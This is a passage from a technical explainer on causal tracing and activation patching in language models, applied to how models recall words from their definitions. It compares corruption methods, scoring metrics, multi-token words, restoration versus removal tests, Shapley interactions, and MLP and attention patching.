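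Restoring an early state then returns one clean word among eight noisy ones. If the model needs "sandpiper", "North American" and "uplands" together, restoring any one of them fails and the map is nearly blank, although all the words matter. This affects longer definitions more, so an average over definitions of different lengths mixes the importance of a word with the amount of damage around it. The layer 3 result in Kulumba and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, because noise in the neighbouring tokens can hide what a clean state contributes.

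A matched pair of definitions, which differ in one distinguishing term, avoids most of this damage. For example, "a female horse" should lead to "mare" and "a male horse" to "stallion", and an experimenter can check that the model gives the expected answer to each. But the comparison leaves out whatever the two runs share. Both definitions are about horses and have a noun as the answer, so the map cannot show how the model uses "horse" to arrive at words for horses. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but misses the parts that identify the answer as a country.

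Different pairs trace different differences:

| Corrupted definition | Expected answer | What the map follows |
|---|---|---|
| a male horse | stallion | sex |
| a female chicken | hen | species |
| a male chicken | rooster | sex and species |
| noise on all three words | none in particular | the whole definition, and the difference between English and noise |

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses this approach to study how models count letters. It starts with a prompt about the number of a's in "apple" and changes either the word or the letter to be counted, producing one map that traces the word and another that traces the letter.

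Swapping a single word also determines more of the map in advance. Before the first layer, the "male" prompt differs from the "female" prompt only at that word, so restoring the vector there recreates the clean run exactly and gives a recovery of 1. Restoring "horse" before the first layer gives 0, because its vector is the same in both prompts. Both values follow from the swap, so they aren't evidence of how the model works. The map is useful for showing where the effect goes next, whether to "horse", to the prompt phrase or straight to the answer position.

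To rank "female" against "horse", the experimenter has to swap each word in turn and compare how far the probability of "mare" falls, because one such map cannot show which word matters more. The comparison depends on the replacements, since "pony" is closer to "horse" than "chicken" is.

Many definitions can't be changed slightly to define another term. The definition of "edge" can be changed to "the boundary of a country", which leads to "border", but most changes to the sandpiper's definition describe no known bird. Random common words of equal token length, as in Kulumba and colleagues' test, are a workable substitute. They remove the definition's meaning and keep the individual vectors familiar, although the sequence is still nonsense.

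### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The score a model gives each token before it computes probabilities is called a logit. A word's probability depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary:

P(word) = exp(logit of word) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The logit difference uses only two of them, the target word's logit minus that of a chosen rival. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete prediction with the one from the clean run:

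KL = sum over all tokens v of P_clean(v) · log(P_clean(v) / P(v))

It is 0 when the two predictions are identical, so a successful restoration lowers it.

Definitions make this choice harder than facts do, because several words often fit. Suppose that "edge", "border" and "rim" each have a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run. Restoring state A raises the logits of all three by 3. Restoring state B raises only the logit of "edge", by 1. All other logits, including that of "centre", stay the same in both cases.

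| Change after restoration | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| probability of "edge" | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| combined probability of the three words | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| logit difference, "edge" minus "border" | 0 | +1 |
| logit difference, "edge" minus "centre" | +3 | +1 |

State A restores the general meaning of the definition. If it had raised "edge" alone by the same amount, the probability of "edge" would have gained 0.27 instead of 0.17, but it also raises the near-synonyms. State A has no effect on the logit difference between "edge" and "border", but it has three times the effect of state B on the difference between "edge" and "centre". Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable answers is a simple way to measure the general meaning, while the logit difference between two near-synonyms shows what makes the model prefer one.

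The choice of rival therefore determines what the score measures. "Mare" minus "stallion" tests for sex, and "mare" minus "hen" tests for species. "Mare" minus "horse" tests what makes the model give the specific word instead of repeating the category term. Replacing words in the prompt supplies a natural rival, which is the answer to the altered prompt. Adding noise doesn't supply one, and in their comparison Zhang and Nanda used the rival from the replacement prompt.

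With symmetrical pairs, the logit difference can indicate recovery when a restored state has only disrupted the model. Suppose the logit of "mare" minus the logit of "stallion" is +4 for "a female horse" and −4 for "a male horse". If the disruption makes the two logits equal, the difference is 0. That counts as a normalised recovery of 0.5, although the model has recovered no information about the answer. Checking the logits separately reveals this, because the logit of "stallion" falls and the logit of "mare" doesn't rise.

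Probability has a different weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A state may therefore look important only because the probability was already close to the steep part of its range. This problem is worse for measures based on rank, such as whether "edge" is the first choice, because they change only when the word overtakes another.

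Scoring by probability can also miss states that work against the answer. In the John and Mary task, replacement lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so no restored head could reduce it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as harmful if its effect was below about −0.027. One head known to work against the correct name had an effect of −0.022, so it was missed with probability but detected with the logit difference.

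The score can even change which token appears to matter most. In the factual-recall test, Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last token of the subject and divided by the same sum for the middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token has more than four times the effect of the middle tokens when the corruption is replacement and the score is probability, but the middle tokens have the larger effect when the corruption is noise and the score is logit difference. A claim that a model relies mostly on the last word of a definition would need to hold for all four combinations of corruption and score.

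Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found the same problem in newer models. In EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, the attention outputs at the last subject token looked more important than the MLP outputs at the answer position when measured by probability, but not when measured by logits. They based their main conclusions on the logit of the answer. This score doesn't require a competing answer for comparison, but it also rises when a state raises the logits of many words together.

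KL divergence doesn't need a rival either, and it measures whether restoring a state brings back the clean probabilities of "border" and "rim" as well as "edge". But it also counts every other change. After "is often referred to as:", a model may split its probability between starting with the noun and starting with "the" or "an", and a state that restores only the clean balance between these options will lower the divergence. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores, since this takes almost no extra compute once the run is complete, and trusting the logit difference most where the scores disagree. For definitions with close synonyms, this advice holds only if the rival is well chosen.

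### Small gaps

The corruption also determines the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, and a small gap inflates normalised recovery. The gap is likely to be small when the two definitions in a pair are close in meaning, or when the changed word has little effect on the model. In the second case, the normalised map can look as vivid as any other even though the word hardly matters.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* sets recovery ratios below the 5th percentile or above the 95th to the values at those percentiles. This keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the average but leaves moderately inflated ones unchanged.

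*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that divide their MLPs into "experts" and use only some of them for each token. To exclude weak cases, its main test admits a fact only if the clean margin is at least 1.0 and noise lowers the score by at least 0.5. Halving both thresholds doubled the number of usable facts from 256 to 512, and the main pattern stayed the same in the added facts. The paper also repeats its main measurement at different noise levels, with the layer and expert fixed beforehand so that they are not chosen again at each level. Both checks would suit a study of definitions, although a strict filter further narrows the sample to words that the model recalls confidently.

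Dividing by the corrupted probability instead of the gap causes the reverse problem. Zhang and Nanda examined such a score from earlier work on arithmetic and found extremely sharp peaks under replacement. The corruption had pushed the correct answer's probability close to zero, so dividing by it magnified every difference between layers. For example, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold increase, but the model still gives the correct answer only 1% of the time.

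### Target words of several tokens

All of these scores apply to one token, but many target words have several, and some targets, like "water faucet", are more than one word. Fierro and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. If the model would put an article or other filler before the answer, they add it to the prompt so that the next token is the answer's first token.

Scoring only the first token of a word is often enough. Suppose a model splits "stallion" into "stall" and "ion". In the clean run, "stall" has a probability of 0.20, and "ion" has a probability of 0.95 after "stall". In the corrupted run, these fall to 0.01 and 0.90. The word's probability is the product of the two, so it falls from 0.19 to 0.009. Its natural logarithm falls by 3.05, and the first token accounts for 3.00 of that. The second token's probability changes little because the model can complete "stall"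 from its knowledge of spelling, with little help from the definition.

Scoring only the first token fails when that token could begin many words. "Sand" could begin "sandpiper", "sandbox" or "sandstone", and two answers that share a first token have a logit difference of zero at that token. The experimenter can instead sum the log probabilities of all the target's tokens, scoring each one with the target's earlier tokens added to the prompt in all three runs. Keeping only single-token targets avoids the problem but limits the study mostly to common words.

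The prompt could also list the possible answers, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does by giving the same five options in both prompts of each factual pair. For definitions, a list could exclude near-synonyms and make the choice of rival explicit. But it would also contain the target word, so the model could copy "mare" instead of recalling it. The map would then describe a multiple-choice test rather than the reverse dictionary task.

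## What an effect at a word's position says about that word

Suppose the restoration map for "a female horse", which should lead to "mare", shows the largest effect at "horse" in layer 10. The model could be relying mainly on the word "horse", or this position could by layer 10 hold a combination of "female" and "horse" that brings back "mare". Even before the first layer, where each position holds only its own word, the size of an effect depends on which other words are still corrupted.

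### Token and position

Restoring the vector at "horse" before the first layer restores only that word, but the state there after layer 10 also contains what the earlier layers added to it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored late state includes the effects of clean versions of the components in all the layers before it. Restoring that state can therefore bring back the answer while those earlier components are still corrupted.

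They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer then turns the combined information at "Peace" into a high score for "Prize". Restoring the input vector of either word alone has no effect, because the circuit needs both. Restoring the neuron's output fully restores the prediction of "Prize". A restoration map of this circuit would show a strong effect at "Peace" and none at "Nobel", although the two words matter equally.

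Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this kind of transfer in Llama2-7B. They took words that the model's tokenizer keeps whole and split them into two pieces, such as "po" + "or" for "poor" and "err" + "or" for "error". The model reassembles "poor" well but "error" badly. They measured success by comparing the state at the second piece, near the end of the network, with the state that the unsplit word produces. They then copied states from the "poor" run into the "error" run to see whether the result resembled "poor".

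The second piece, "or", is the same in both runs, so any difference between the runs must come from the first piece. At the position of "or", copying outputs from the first layer had no effect, but copying the attention output of the second layer (Layer 1 in the paper, which counts from 0) closed 53% of the gap between the runs. At the position of the first piece, copying the state at the input closed most of the gap, as expected, because only that token differs. This effect faded over the next few layers.

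How quickly the first piece's position stopped being essential depended on how the model encodes word order. In models with rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, this happened by Layer 1 or 2. In models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, the first piece's position remained essential through Layers 5 to 8.

A word can remain important for the answer after the effect at its own position has disappeared, because its information has moved elsewhere and changing the old copy no longer matters. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar movement over longer distances in sentences like "I know who the man saw", in which "who" stands for the missing object of the verb. The model processes a word like "who" at its own position in the early layers, and attention in the middle layers then carries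 the information to the verb at the end.

Transfer between the separate words of a definition may be weaker than transfer within a split word. As a control, Busigin and Pinter used ordinary pairs with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the same attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs and 50.8% for split words, on a measure that suits both. But "the" and "a" hardly change what "cat" means, whereas adding "female" to "horse" defines a different word, "mare". The result for "female horse" could fall anywhere between the two figures.

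### Word order

"A female horse" and "a horse that is female" define the same term using the same two content words. Attention carries information only forwards, so of these two words' positions, only the later one can hold information about both. That position is "horse" in the first definition and "female" in the second. If the model needs both words, the strong effect in the middle layers should therefore appear at whichever comes last, although the two words matter equally in either order.

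This is a prediction. The experiments on split words and syntax support the mechanism behind it, but they don't compare two orders of the same definition. Swapping one word fixes part of the map in advance, and the word order determines which part:

| Clean definition | Word changed | Recovery at "female" | Recovery at "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a female horse | female → male | 1 at the input | 0 at the input, may rise later |
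| a female horse | horse → chicken | 0 in every layer | 1 at the input |
| a horse that is female | female → male | 1 at the input | 0 in every layer |
| a horse that is female | horse → chicken | 0 at the input, may rise later | 1 at the input |

The zeros that hold in every layer come from positions before the changed word, where the clean and corrupted states are identical.

If the prediction is right, averaging over many definitions will mix the importance of a kind of word with its usual place in the sentence. Category terms would look stronger in definitions where they follow an adjective and weaker where "that" or "of" comes next. Researchers who find strong middle-layer effects at category terms should therefore check whether those effects persist when other content words follow.

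However, the strong cell doesn't have to fall on the last word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that a model may recognise "The Eiffel Tower" as soon as it has processed "The", "E" and "iff". Similarly, a model may identify the defined term before the definition ends. If "the boundary" is enough for "edge", then "surface" adds little. The model may also combine the words only in the prompt phrase, in which case neither "female" nor "horse" would have a strong cell in the middle layers.

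An experimenter can find out what a late state at the last word contains by taking it from several different runs. Let the corrupted prompt be "a male chicken", and overwrite the state at "chicken" after layer 10:

- The state from "a female chicken" differs only in what attention has brought from the earlier word. If it makes "hen" more probable than "rooster", information about "female" has reached this position.
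- The state from "a male horse" changes the last word and keeps "male" before it. If it makes "stallion" probable, the position supplies information about "horse".
- The state from "a female horse" changes both. If it makes "mare" probable, this one position supplies enough of both words for the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a similar separation for their toy circuit, with one set of corrupted prompts that replaces only "Nobel" and another that replaces only "Peace".

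### Words of several tokens

Many words in a definition have more than one token, so a word may occupy several positions. If the tokenizer splits "sandpiper" into "sand" and "piper", restoring the input vector of "piper" alone restores only a fragment with a different meaning. The experimenter has to restore both pieces together to learn what the word contributes. In later layers, it is less clear which positions to restore, because the model may have combined the pieces at one of them.

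Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that language models assemble a word from its pieces mainly at the last piece, in the early and middle layers. In one experiment, they split single-token words such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", ran Llama2-7B on them in context, and found the vocabulary item whose input vector was closest to the state at the last piece. In layer 15, the closest item was the original word more than 80% of the time, and for 93.2% of the words it was the original word in at least one layer.

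Kaplan and colleagues needed a different test for words that always take several tokens, because these words have no vector of their own in the vocabulary. They inserted the state at the word's last token into a prompt for repeating a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with the state from every layer. This failure doesn't prove that the model never assembled those words, but it makes the last token a less secure choice for them.

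The same study shows the two steps of the assembly. In two-token words, attention from the last token to the one before it was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by as much as 90%. After that, the outputs of some MLPs began to resemble the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted those outputs, in about 5% of layers, the word appeared at the last token 18% of the time, down from 85%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

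Another experiment tested whether the model needs the assembled word to answer. With split country names, Llama2-7B named the right capital 88% of the time. Random deletions reduced this to 74%, and deleting the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%.

Longer words need more layers to gather their information into the last piece. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the last piece held enough information to close 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. In three-piece words, information from the middle piece reached this level by Layer 3, while information from the first piece, which is farther away, reached it by Layer 5.

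Feucht and colleagues found that the last piece also loses information about individual tokens. They trained linear classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the token at that position. Other tokens didn't show this drop. A linear classifier can miss information that a later layer still uses, so some information about the individual tokens may remain. But after the early layers, the state at "piper" is probably better described as the state for "sandpiper" than for "piper".

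Models also differ in how they combine the pieces. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, added the vectors of two pieces, such as "li" and "mit", and tested whether the sum matched the vector for "limit". They first fitted one linear mapping between the sums and the whole-word vectors, using 2,745 words, and tested it on 687 others. Addition worked better than multiplication or taking differences in all six models, but the match varied:

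| Models | Match when the model processed each piece separately |
|---|---|
| Aya-expanse, Gemma 2 | strong, including in late layers |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | good in early layers, falling in later ones |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | moderate at the input, then almost none |

When the models processed both pieces in the same context, the match improved in all six, and it reached high values in the middle layers of the Llama models. These results come from comparing vectors without intervening on the models, so they don't show what a model uses. They do suggest that a piece of a word might have a partial effect on its own in one model family, but have an effect only in combination with the other piece in a different family.

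The way a tokenizer splits a word also affects the states. In Busigin and Pinter's example, Llama2-7B predicts nearly the same next words after "ad" + "vanced" as after the unsplit "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if a new word had begun at "d". These differences shrink as a model trains but don't disappear. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared different splits of the same programming prompts as OLMo-2-7B trained. The states at the end of the prompt grew more alike in most layers, but the average difference in the final layer increased. Two models with different tokenizers may therefore give different maps for the same definition partly because they split its words differently.

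### Names and fixed phrases

A phrase can also work as a unit. The sandpiper's definition contains "North American", and restoring "North" without "American" recovers little information about the place. The best evidence on how models assemble phrases comes from names.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a way to have a model describe one of its own hidden states in words. They saved the state at the last token of a name and inserted it into a different prompt, in place of a meaningless "x". The new prompt gave three examples of names with short descriptions, so the model continued with a description of whatever the inserted state represented. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", they took the state at "Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B:

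| Layer | Gist of the description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state at "Wales" first represents Wales alone, then "Princess of Wales", and finally the full name. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) describe the general pattern as the model taking in the words of a name in reverse order, but add that researchers still have to study it at scale. In the original paper, the team tested 200 very popular and 200 obscure names. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less similar. Obscure names had much lower similarity scores.

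Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion can add information that the inserted state didn't contain. For example, a model that receives only "Princess of Wales" might well name Diana because she is the most famous holder of the title. Running the same test on "Princess of Wales" without "Diana" would show how much of the description at layer 6 is a guess.

If definitions behave like names, the state at "surface" in "the boundary of a surface" will incorporate nearby words first and "boundary" a few layers later. The layer at which restoring "surface" starts to work would then depend partly on how far back the other important words are. But definitions may behave differently, because a given definition may never have appeared in the model's training data, whereas "Diana, Princess of Wales" appeared many times as a fixed phrase. The low scores for obscure names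 suggest that a model combines words less completely when the combination is unfamiliar.

Identifying units automatically is difficult. Feucht and colleagues scored token sequences by how much information about the separate tokens disappeared in the early layers. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences their method found for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% for Llama-3-8b. The method also missed nearly all such words and names in the text. For definitions, it is safer to choose the units by hand and restore all the tokens in each unit together.

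### Why restoration and removal disagree

Restoring a single word at the input avoids the problem of position, but the other words are still corrupted. A removal test instead damages one word and leaves the rest intact. The result of one test doesn't imply the result of the other because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoration tests whether a component is *sufficient* to bring the answer back, and removal tests whether it is *necessary* to keep it.

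In an invented example, a definition has two content words, A and B, and v is the target word's probability when only the words in brackets are intact. Here v(none) = 0.05 and v(AB) = 0.60. Three kinds of model could produce these values. In the first, the probability rises only when both words are intact, as may be true of "female" and "horse" for "mare". In the second, either word alone is enough for the full rise, as might happen with "a timepiece that shows the time" for "clock". In the third, each word adds half of the rise, whether or not the other is intact.

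| | Both needed | Either enough | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) and v(B) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| gain from restoring either word | 0 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| loss from removing either word | 0.55 | 0 | 0.275 |

If the model needs both words, restoring either one alone makes it look irrelevant, while removing either one alone makes it look responsible for the entire effect. If either word is enough, the results are reversed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first arrangement an AND gate and the second an OR gate, and describes a third, the ADDER gate, in which the parts' effects add up. It proves that both methods find all the parts of an ADDER gate, but only removal finds all the parts of an AND gate and only restoration finds all the parts of an OR gate.

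With two words, the restoration and removal tests use the same runs. Restoring A in the corrupted prompt and removing B from the clean one both leave A intact and B corrupted. Restoration compares this run with v(none), and removal compares it with v(AB). With three or more words, the two tests need different runs.

Finding no gain from restoring "female" is therefore weak evidence that the word is unimportant, especially in a definition that combines a category with a distinguishing property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a clean state may also be incompatible with the corrupted context around it.

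Removal can also be misleading when it doesn't lower the score. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which take over when another head fails. In one study they cite, this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original head lowered the score by much less than that head normally contributes.

### Shapley values and interactions

A natural response is to average the two tests. This leads to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a definition, imagine restoring the words one at a time in every possible order and recording how much each word adds when its turn comes. The word's Shapley value is the average of these additions. With two words, A comes either first or second:

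Shapley value of A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

The first bracket is the gain from restoring A, and the second is the loss from removing it. The three cases give:

- both needed: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.275
- either enough: ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0 = 0.275
- independent: ½ × 0.275 + ½ × 0.275 = 0.275

A and B have the same Shapley value in each case. The two values always add up to the total effect of 0.55, which ordinary restoration effects need not do. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show how the words combine, because it is the same for all three models even though they use the words in completely different ways.

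The interaction term keeps that information:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

If the model needs both words, the interaction term is 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = +0.55. If either word is enough, it is 0.60 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.05 = −0.55. If the words contribute independently, it is 0. The interaction term also equals the loss from removing a word minus the gain from restoring it, so the difference between the two tests' results measures how the words combine.

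Busigin and Pinter's results include interactions of both signs, but between parts of the network rather than words of a definition. Copying the output of one attention head closed 17% of the gap, and copying two others together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, which is 15 percentage points more than the sum. In a separate test, they damaged the states at the middle pieces of longer words, which pass information to the last piece. Damaging all of these states together did 1.4 to 1.6 times as much harm as the sum of the effects of damaging each one alone. When only one was damaged, the others evidently compensated for some of the loss.

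The scale of the score can create an interaction by itself. Suppose each word adds the same amount to the log-odds of "mare", whether or not the other is intact. The log-odds then rise from −2.94 with neither word to −1.27 with one and 0.41 with both, and the interaction on this scale is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.60. Restoring a word gains 0.17, removing one loses 0.38, and the interaction is +0.21, entirely because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear. Before concluding that a model combines two words, we should check that the interaction also appears in log-odds or in logit differences.

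### What pairs and larger sets cost

For a definition of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

Shapley value of i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly those words come before *i*. An exact calculation therefore needs v for all 2ⁿ combinations of intact and corrupted words, and each combination takes a run of the model. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies the method to the risk sections of company reports, describes this as feasible for an average report with five headings, which has 32 combinations.

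*CausalPrune* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, derives a condition under which a single-token score approximates the Shapley value well. The token's contribution must hardly change when other tokens are added or removed. This condition fails badly when the model needs both "female" and "horse", because each word's contribution changes from 0 to 0.55 when the other is added.

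The sandpiper's definition has nine words. If the experimenter treats all the tokens of a word as one group and restores the chosen words in the same layer, a model of 28 layers needs the following numbers of runs for each sample of noise:

| Words restored together | Runs in one layer | Runs in 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| one | 9 | 252 |
| two | 36 | 1,008 |
| three | 84 | 2,352 |
| every combination | 512 | 14,336 |

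Restoring pairs of words is computationally feasible, but it can miss words that only have an effect in larger groups. If recalling a target requires three words together, restoring any one or two of them has no effect, so the interaction within each pair is zero while the third word is corrupted. The Shapley value detects all three words and gives each a third of the total effect.

There are two good ways to save runs. The first is to restore sets of words only at the input, which reduces the full set of combinations from 14,336 runs to 512. The input is also the right place to test which words matter, since later states mix them. The second is to group the words into larger units. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which measures interactions to study what further training changes in a model, notes that the units need not be tokens. It also reports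 that only a small fraction of interactions are large, so approximate methods can concentrate on those. Grouping the sandpiper's definition into "large", "plover-like", "sandpiper" and "of North American fields and uplands" leaves 16 combinations. The experimenter then can't tell whether "North American" matters more than "uplands", but can split that unit later if it proves important.

Restoring each word once and removing each word once takes only 18 runs for the nine words, and a large difference between a word's two results shows that it interacts with at least one other word. This is a sensible first step, but it can miss a word that the model can use. Suppose a model produces "wristwatch" from "a timepiece worn on the wrist that shows the time", and that it needs "wrist" along with either "timepiece" or "shows the time". Restoring "timepiece" alone has no effect because "wrist" is still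 corrupted, and removing it has no effect because "shows the time" takes its place. Both tests therefore give zero for "timepiece", and its effect appears only when it is restored together with "wrist".

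## Restoring layers, MLP outputs and attention outputs

Restoring words at the input can show which words a model needs, but not which parts of the network use them. To find those parts, an experimenter can restore only the MLP output or only the attention output at a position and leave the rest of the hidden state corrupted.

### Single components and windows

Each layer adds an attention output and an MLP output to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues number layers from 0, so the state after layer 15 is the sum of 33 terms: the input vector and two outputs from each of 16 layers. Restoring the hidden state gives the whole sum its clean value, while restoring only the MLP output of layer 15 corrects one term and leaves the other 32 corrupted. Restoring single outputs had small effects, which suggested to Meng and colleagues that the decisive information accumulates over several layers.

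They therefore restored a window of ten adjacent outputs of the same kind together, from four layers before the layer marked on the map to five layers after it. A peak at layer 17 could come from anywhere in layers 13 to 22. Windows are shorter near the ends of the network. The window covers six layers at layer 0 and ten at layer 4, so a rise over the first few layers of a map may partly reflect the growing window.

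A window of ten layers is 21% of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, but 36% of the 28 layers in GPT-J. Fierro and colleagues instead set the window to 12% of each model's layers, which is five layers in EuroLLM. This makes maps of different models easier to compare. As the comparison of joint and summed effects showed, restoring a window can have a larger effect than the sum of its layers' separate effects.

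Like a late hidden state, a clean MLP output carries the results of earlier clean layers. Restoring the MLP output at "surface" in layer 10 could therefore make the model recall "edge" again even if the MLP only passed on a combination that attention had made in layer 3.

### The early and late sites in GPT-2 XL

The best-known results of this kind are from Meng and colleagues (2022). They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, with ten noise samples for each fact. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. The table shows the largest average effects.

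| What they restored | Position | Layer | Indirect effect (percentage points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden state | last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| ten MLP outputs | last subject token | 17 (centre) | 6.6 | 35% |
| ten attention outputs | last subject token | not given | 1.6 | 9% |
| ten attention outputs | answer position | 32 (centre) | 8.0 | 43% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the rows overlap. For example, the hidden state after layer 15 already includes the MLP outputs of the layers below it.

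Meng and colleagues call the peak at the last subject token the early site and the peak near the prediction the late site. From these results, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token recall the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the answer position.

The early site might have been a side effect of where the noise ends, since the last subject token is also the last corrupted token. To check this, they also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat weaker but still peaked at the last subject token.

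The last token isn't always the one that matters. In "Windows Media Player", "Windows" triggered recall of the manufacturer, and in "Mitsubishi Electric", "Mitsubishi" determined the model's answer about where the headquarters are. In a sentence about a performer, no part of the name had a decisive effect, and the model's answer, "piano", seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing" in the prompt.

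In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, restoring a state before the last subject token lowered the correct answer's probability on average, possibly because a fragment of a name points to a different subject. Similarly, restoring "boundary" while "surface" stays corrupted might lead a model to favour "border" over "edge".

Part of the late-site result follows from how the model works. The token at the answer position is not corrupted, so the noise can affect that position only through attention. If the experimenter restores the attention outputs there in every layer, the first MLP receives a clean input and produces a clean output. The second layer then starts from a clean state, and so does every later layer, so recovery would be exactly 1 in any model. We therefore know in advance that attention at the answer position matters, but we need the experiment to find the range of layers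 in which it does.

### Severed paths

Restoring a hidden state doesn't show which later components turn it into an answer. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored a state and stopped either the later MLPs or the later attention blocks at the same position from responding to it. The MLP version has four steps:

1. In the corrupted run, save the MLP outputs at the chosen position.
2. In a new corrupted run, restore the clean hidden state at that position after layer *l*.
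3. In every later layer, overwrite the MLP output at that position with the saved corrupted value.
4. Compare the indirect effect with the effect of the same restoration without step 3.

Suppose restoring the state at "surface" after layer 3 raises the probability of "edge" by 0.30, but by only 0.06 when the experimenter freezes the later MLPs. Four fifths of the effect then depends on how those MLPs process the clean state.

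In GPT-2 XL, states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the later MLPs at the last subject token were frozen, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such transition. The gap between the effects with and without frozen MLPs must close eventually, because fewer MLPs remain to be frozen as the layer *l* rises, so the informative result is the layer where it closes. Here, that layer suggests that the middle-layer MLPs had already made their contribution and that the higher states contained the information the model needed.

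Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, ran the same test on GPT-J with 501 facts. Restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect in this model. However, freezing attention did not change the effects of restoring hidden states, while freezing the MLPs greatly reduced those effects up to layer 8. The researchers conclude that MLPs recall the fact, and that early attention probably gathers the pieces of the name.

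This conclusion is plausible, but the test is less sensitive to attention than to MLPs. An MLP works only on the restored state, so freezing it removes a computation with a clean input. Attention also draws on the earlier subject tokens, which are still corrupted, so it can bring in little clean information from them even when it isn't frozen. Freezing it therefore removes little. The severed-path test can show that MLPs are needed after a name has been assembled, but it can't rule out that attention was essential in assembling it.

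### Attention knockout

Blocking attention in a clean run avoids this problem, because every token still has its correct information. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced this method as attention knockout. It uses the same mechanism that prevents a model from attending to later tokens. Attention computes a score for each available position and converts the scores into weights:

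weight of position c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all available positions

Setting a position's attention score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero. The experimenter does this in every attention head for a range of layers and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Because the weights must add up to 1, the other positions gain what the blocked one loses. If the weights at the colon are 0.5 on "surface", 0.3 on "as" and 0.2 on the colon itself, blocking "surface" raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. A fall in probability can therefore come partly from the extra weight on the other positions.

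Knockout is a removal test for a connection between two positions, and it doesn't depend on a choice of noise or replacement words.

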